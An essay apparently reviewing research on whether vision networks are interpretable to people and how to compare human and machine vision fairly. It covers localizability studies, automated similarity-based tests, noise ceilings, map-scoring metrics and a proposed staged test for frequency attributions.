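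The researchers studied six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four were the foundation models DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images and text. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image of it, nine photographs that activated it, and RISE maps showing where it was active in those photographs.

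To measure localizability, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The score compares the click with a RISE map of that photograph. If $p$ is the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the corresponding share for the map's mean value, then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

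Suppose a map has a small bright area, so that a fraction $p_\mu = 0.70$ of its pixels are below the mean. A click on a pixel brighter than 85 percent of the map scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at the mean scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance. But clicks at random positions would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 for this map. The random-clicking baseline therefore still varies between features and is lower for those with concentrated activity.

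To measure whether people could name a feature, the researchers asked for a short description. They used CLIP to score its plausibility, meaning how well it matched the most active parts of the nine photographs. Another program measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The last column of the table comes from an abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

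| Model | Localizability | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Broad similarity alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 47.5% |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 40.8% |

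All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. When Colin and colleagues scored the clicks with a different attribution method, the broad order of the models stayed the same. The comparison may still favour the models trained on labelled images, because the experimenters chose features that mattered for assigning category labels, which is the task those models had learned.

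People's confidence was a poor indicator of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last for both localizability and agreement between descriptions.

Features were easier to locate and describe in models whose features were active in small areas, a property that had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability. The scoring can't easily explain this correlation, since random clicks on such features score lower. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. They compared individual units, while the 0.91 comes from averages for six models.

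### Were human-aligned models easier to interpret?

Whether a model's alignment with people predicts its localizability depends on the kind of alignment. Colin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.14) between localizability and a model's reliance on the same image regions as people. They also compared the models with human similarity judgments, in which a person picks the odd one out of three pictures. Agreement with people on broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass, had a correlation of 0.84 with localizability, but agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between two butterfly species, did not predict it.

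Broad similarity may matter because people can more easily understand a feature that groups things as they do. But the evidence is preliminary. The 0.84 is the ordinary correlation between the table's two columns. Their rank correlation is 0.77, which is not statistically significant with only six models ($p$ of about 0.10). In a second data set on broad similarity, the correlation was 0.71 and also not significant. The study tested several kinds of alignment against three measures of interpretability, so one or two significant results could easily arise by chance.

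### Replacing participants with a similarity model

Tests with human participants are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data to help researchers develop automatic tests. According to Colin and colleagues, a later test by Zimmermann and others replaced human answers with a measure of perceptual similarity, and its results correlated with human results.

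*AutoPsych*, a conference abstract by Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), extends this approach. It uses similarity models such as DreamSim and LPIPS, which were trained to imitate human judgments of how alike two pictures look. An odd-one-out task measures whether the pictures that most activate a unit resemble one another. For example, if two pictures of wheels activate a unit and a picture of a cat doesn't, the similarity model should rate the cat as the least similar of the three. A second version compares sets of units to estimate how many different concepts they cover.

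Unlike methods that use a language model to describe each unit, AutoPsych doesn't require a feature to have a name, so it could compare sparse autoencoders with other ways of finding features. On an earlier automatic index, from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), features from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than single neurons, and features from K-means, a simpler method that groups similar patterns of activity, scored higher still. Without human answers for the same features, we can't tell whether people would prefer the same method.

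The substitution assumes that a person will understand a unit if the pictures that activate it most get a high score from the similarity model. But a unit might respond to wheels on trains, bicycles and toys. A person could spot the wheel in each picture, while a model that compares whole pictures might give them a low score. Conversely, ten pictures of birds against blue sky look alike, but a person can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the bird or to the sky.

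It also assumes that the similarity model makes the relevant judgments the way people do. The six transformers agreed with people on 84 to 88 percent of fine similarity judgments but only 41 to 51 percent of broad ones, where guessing would give 33 percent. If DreamSim or LPIPS has the same weakness, it may underrate units that group things by meaning. *AutoPsych* doesn't report how well its scores agree with people's answers on the same tasks.

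An automatic test is more likely to be wrong if developers train networks to score well on it, as Zimmermann and colleagues hope they eventually will. Training could favour units whose pictures score well under the similarity model but mean nothing to people. Researchers would have to show people units from the newly trained network to detect this, because the test's agreement with people on older networks might not hold for the new one.

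## What must a fair test against human vision control?

A difference between people and a network can come from the way an experiment tests them. Shimon Ullman and his co-workers cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last small step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average. Vision algorithms given the same crops lost only 0.14, and Ullman's group concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack.

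Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, objected that these crops marked the limit of human recognition, which need not be the limit for an algorithm. They ran a similar search with BagNet-33, a network that combines evidence from small patches, and found that it also had an abrupt limit, with an average fall of 0.99. The human figure of 0.71 is an average over people who fail at slightly different points, whereas one network's probability can jump from almost 1 to almost 0, so the larger fall doesn't mean that the network's limit is sharper. But the result undermines the original argument, because the apparent difference came largely from testing networks on crops chosen for people.

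Tests of attribution maps often have the reverse problem. A person may fail to recognise the object in an explanation-masked image because they need different pixels from those the network uses, so the failure is not evidence that the map is unfaithful.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to such cases. Competence is a system's underlying ability, and performance is what it does under the conditions of a test. A native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows that the past tense is "swam". To separate the two, experimenters can impose human limits on the network or the network's limits on people, or they can give each a version of the task that suits it, as Funke and colleagues did with the crops.

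In one of Firestone's examples, researchers designed adversarial changes to fool networks that received images through a model of the human retina. The changes also fooled people who saw the images briefly. In another, people labeled apparently meaningless patterns using only the labels available to the network, and agreed with its strange answers more often than chance would predict. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter the brightness of any pixel on an ordinary screen. No human observer could confirm or refute an attribution map that marks such a change.

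Some differences between human and machine vision remain after these adjustments. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, a task on which nine networks had performed close to chance. However, Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to high accuracy on such problems with 28,000 images. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that networks succeed at this task only when the test images resemble the training images. Conclusions about what networks can do must therefore specify both the network and the range of images.

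High accuracy also doesn't show how a system solves a task. Funke and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 to distinguish closed outlines from open ones, which it did with 99.95 percent accuracy. People are thought to solve this task by linking line segments across the picture. But BagNet-33 reached almost 90 percent using patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and its heatmaps showed that it often detected an open outline from the end of a short line. The heatmaps don't explain the ResNet-50, which still did well when the experimenters added short lines elsewhere in the picture, while BagNet-33 failed. So an explanation of one system can't be assumed to hold for another, including a person, just because both solve the task.

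### The dispute over networks as models of human vision

Researchers disagree about how much such findings count against networks as models of human vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that networks account for almost no results from psychological research. They criticise what they call prediction-based experiments, which measure how well a network predicts human answers or brain activity over a varied set of pictures. Faces, for example, share a colour and texture as well as a shape, so a network could predict the responses to them from texture while people rely on shape. A controlled experiment, which changes one property at a time, can separate the two.

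Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call networks promising but not yet adequate models of object recognition. Among 52 networks tested on distorted images, some were about as accurate as people, but even the best had only about half the error consistency that people have with one another. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, add that such failures describe networks at one point in time, and that for many psychological tasks no other model that works on images succeeds. They want models that both predict and explain.

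In their response, Bowers and colleagues say they do not want to abandon networks, but they reject the idea that a useful model of vision must be able to process photographs. They ask for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

Much of the dispute is about research priorities, but the criticism of prediction-based experiments applies directly to attribution maps. Correlating attribution maps with human maps over ordinary photographs is a prediction-based experiment, and it can't rule out that the attribution maps merely mark edges. A severe test would need photographs in which the network's cue, the human cue and the strongest edges are in different places.

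Wichmann and Geirhos also advise against using AlexNet as the default network, because newer networks behave more like people on most measures. Langlois and colleagues found their highest correlation between attribution maps and human behaviour with AlexNet, so the comparison needs to be repeated with newer networks before it can guide the choice of attribution method for them.

### Showing people and networks comparable pictures

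Viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network that processes an image in a single pass. Wichmann and Geirhos limited it to 200 milliseconds in their experiments, about one fixation, and followed each image immediately with high-contrast noise to reduce the influence of feedback in the brain. Gaze experiments usually show each image for longer. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) studies map comparisons using a data set in which people looked at each picture for 2 seconds, which typically allows four to six fixations. A map of where people looked over several fixations is a poor reference for recognition at a single glance.

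Image size affects how much detail a human map can show. In the same data set, one degree of visual angle covered about 35 pixels, so a picture 224 pixels wide would span 6.4 degrees. The researchers blurred each fixation with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was one degree. At that width, the blur halves the contrast of map patterns that have 1.2 cycles per image and removes almost everything finer. Such a map can help test whether a network uses the left or right side of a picture, but not whether it uses an eye or the fur beside it.

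A fair test should compare masked pictures that show the same amount of the image. In the experiment by Muzellec and colleagues, the object-only images apparently showed about 9 percent of the pixels, while the Bubbles images they were compared with showed 20 percent. People's answers to the object-only images were less consistent, which may be due to the smaller visible area as well as the missing background. A good control would show the same number of pixels in pieces of the same size, chosen by edge strength or from the map of an untrained network.

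What replaces the hidden pixels matters too. Al-Ghetaa (2024), in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, compared ordinary masked images with versions with phase-scrambled backgrounds. Scrambled backgrounds contain a more natural mixture of spatial frequencies than plain grey, but they add noise in the bands people use for recognition. Since neither background is neutral, a result is more convincing if it holds with both.

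### How much agreement is possible?

Human data are noisy, so even a perfect model can't have a correlation of 1 with them. Suppose any two people's maps of a picture have an average correlation of $r$. If the differences between people are random, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average map of $n$ people as

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

and a perfect map of what people have in common would have a correlation of $\sqrt{R_n}$ with that average. This is the noise ceiling.

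The correction can change a result considerably. In the scene task of Christian and colleagues, the average correlation between two people was 0.25. The vision-language model Molmo scored 94 percent of that, so its correlation with one person was about 0.235. The table compares that result with three reference values. The second row assumes ten participants.

| Reference for predicting one person's gaze | Correlation | Molmo's share |
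|---|---|---|
| Another person's gaze | 0.25 | 94% |
| Average gaze of nine other people | 0.43 | 54% |
| Perfect map of what people have in common | 0.50 | 47% |

The last reference value is $\sqrt{R_1} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. Molmo predicted a person's gaze almost as well as another person's gaze did, but it captured less than half of the possible agreement. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for the rank correlations in that study.

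Attribution maps can be noisy as well. LIME, RISE and SmoothGrad use random samples, so two runs on the same network and picture produce different maps. If the two maps have a correlation of 0.64, the ceiling for a single run is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ times what it would be without sampling noise. Without this correction, a method could rank low because the researchers used too few samples.

Some differences between people reflect stable strategies rather than noise. If half of the participants recognise a fox by its head and half by its tail, the average map marks both, even though no participant relied on both. The calculation would treat this disagreement as random error and lower the ceiling. Testing each person twice can reveal the problem, because the second map from a person with a stable strategy will match their first map better than it matches other people's.

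A ceiling is also little use if the score hardly distinguishes good predictions from bad ones. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* compares networks with people by the cosine similarity of their results across trials. The ceiling was 0.96, and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored 0.85. People were right on 89 percent of the trials and these networks on 70 percent. If each answer counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, a list that gives every trial the same value has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.89} = 0.94$ with a typical person's results, even though it contains no information about which trials are hard. By the same calculation, a network that is right 70 percent of the time would score about 0.84 even if all trials were equally hard for people. Most of the gap between 0.85 and 0.96 may therefore reflect the networks' lower accuracy.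 Error consistency, which corrects for accuracy, would better measure whether networks and people tend to get the same trials wrong.

### Choosing a score for maps

Bylinskii and colleagues studied eight scores for comparing a predicted map with human gaze and found that the scores rank the same maps differently. The most common, AUC, is like a forced choice between a place where people looked and one where they did not. It measures how often the map has the higher value where people looked, counting ties as half.

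In an invented example, a picture has ten regions, and people need only the first two, a fox's muzzle and one ear. Map A marks both but also marks four irrelevant regions, while Map B marks only the muzzle.

| | Muzzle | Ear | Four other regions | Remaining four | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Map A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Map B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

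There are 16 ways to pair a relevant region with an irrelevant one. Map A ranks the relevant region higher in all 16. Map B does so in the eight pairs with the muzzle and ties in the eight with the ear, which gives 12 out of 16 when each tie counts as half. Map B still has the higher correlation, because correlation also depends on how strong the marks are, and map A marks four irrelevant regions almost as strongly as the relevant ones.

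The better score depends on how people will use the map. If an experimenter keeps only the highest-ranked 20 percent of the picture, map A is better because it leaves both the muzzle and the ear visible. If a person looks at the whole heatmap, map A's many false marks could mislead them. Researchers should choose the score before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose the one that favours their method.

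Centre bias can raise either score. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend correlation, among other scores, for benchmarks in which models are supposed to predict people's viewing biases. An attribution map has a different purpose, so a shared preference for the centre shouldn't count in its favour. Suppose its correlation with a human map is 0.35, but a plain blob in the centre has a correlation of 0.6 with the attribution map and 0.5 with the human one. The correlation that remains after removing the blob's influence is

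$$\frac{0.35 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.6^2)(1 - 0.5^2)}} = 0.07$$

This correction can be too strict when the object is in the centre, because the network and people may both really be using it. Photographs with the object near an edge would avoid the problem.

### A staged test for spatial frequency

No published benchmark appears to score attribution methods against a human contrast sensitivity function (CSF). The test proposed below combines published procedures in four steps. It checks an attribution method against networks before comparing it with people.

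The experimenter first trains a network on images whose labels depend on one known octave of spatial frequency. Each training image combines two photographs. One supplies the frequencies from 14 to 28 cycles per image and determines the label, and the other, chosen at random, supplies all other frequencies. Hybrid images of faces and the paired photographs of Yona and Greenfeld are precedents. Scrambling the phase of the other frequencies in a single photograph would be less safe, because the strengths of its gratings could still reveal the category. After training, the network's answer should change when the experimenter replaces the chosen octave, but not when they replace the other frequencies. If the network fails either test, the training has failed, and the network can't be used to judge an attribution method.

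The next step is to apply a frequency attribution method, which scores the contribution of each band instead of each pixel. With seven octave-wide bands, a method that spreads attribution evenly gives each 14 percent. A method that depended only on the picture's contrast would give close to the same result, because photographs have roughly equal power in every octave. A method passes if it gives the chosen octave by far the largest share, and if the largest share moves to the right band in networks trained on other octaves. A method that always favoured 14 to 28 cycles would pass with the original network and fail with the others. A method that fails can't find the answer even in a simple case. Passing shows that a method can find a single isolated band, but not that it can divide credit correctly among bands that carry the same information.

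An ordinary network provides a harder test, since many bands may matter. The experimenter measures its noise-masking curve by adding noise to one band at a time, and compares the curve with the attribution. For weak noise, the gradient makes an exact prediction. If the noise has the same total strength $\sigma$ in every band, and band $b$ contains $N_b$ gratings of strength $c_k$, the standard deviation of the change in the score $S$ is proportional to

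$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{k \in b}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_k}\right)^2}$$

Dividing by $N_b$ is necessary because each octave contains about four times as many gratings as the one below it. A network equally sensitive to every grating would have about four times as much total gradient power in each higher octave, even though noise of equal strength would affect it equally in every octave.

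Agreement at this step shows that the attribution predicts how the network responds to noise. With only seven bands, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the experimenter should also check whether the attribution predicts which individual photographs become difficult. If the prediction holds for weak noise but not strong noise, the gradient is correct for small changes but a poor guide to the masking curve. If it fails for weak noise too, the calculation is wrong or the noise was not weak enough. A method that estimates how much each band contributed to an answer, rather than how sensitive the network is to that band, needs a different check, such as replacing the band with the same band from another photograph.

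Only the last step involves people. They see the same noisy photographs as the network, at a fixed size and for a fixed time, and choose from the same categories. Narrower noise bands and more noise levels than in the online masking experiment would give a more precise human curve. If the attribution has passed the earlier steps but differs from this curve, the network probably differs from people, and the attribution method should not score lower for showing it. If the attribution matches the curve, the network and people are vulnerable to noise at similar frequencies, though they may still use different parts of the photographs.

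Comparing an attribution directly with the human CSF would leave out the network's own masking curve. The invented values below show why this matters. For simplicity, they replace the CSF with a human masking curve, which is a better reference because it measures recognition. The shares in each row add up to 1.

| Band centre (cycles per image) | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
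| Attribution | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Network's sensitivity to noise | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| People's sensitivity to noise | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The attribution has a correlation of 0.97 with the human curve and −0.30 with the curve of the network it is supposed to explain. Someone who compared it only with people would accept it. With the CSF as the reference, even a mismatch would be hard to interpret, because the attribution could be wrong, the network could differ from people, or people could see a band without using it for recognition. The CSF can still be used in the last step to exclude bands that the participants could not have seen at their viewing distance.
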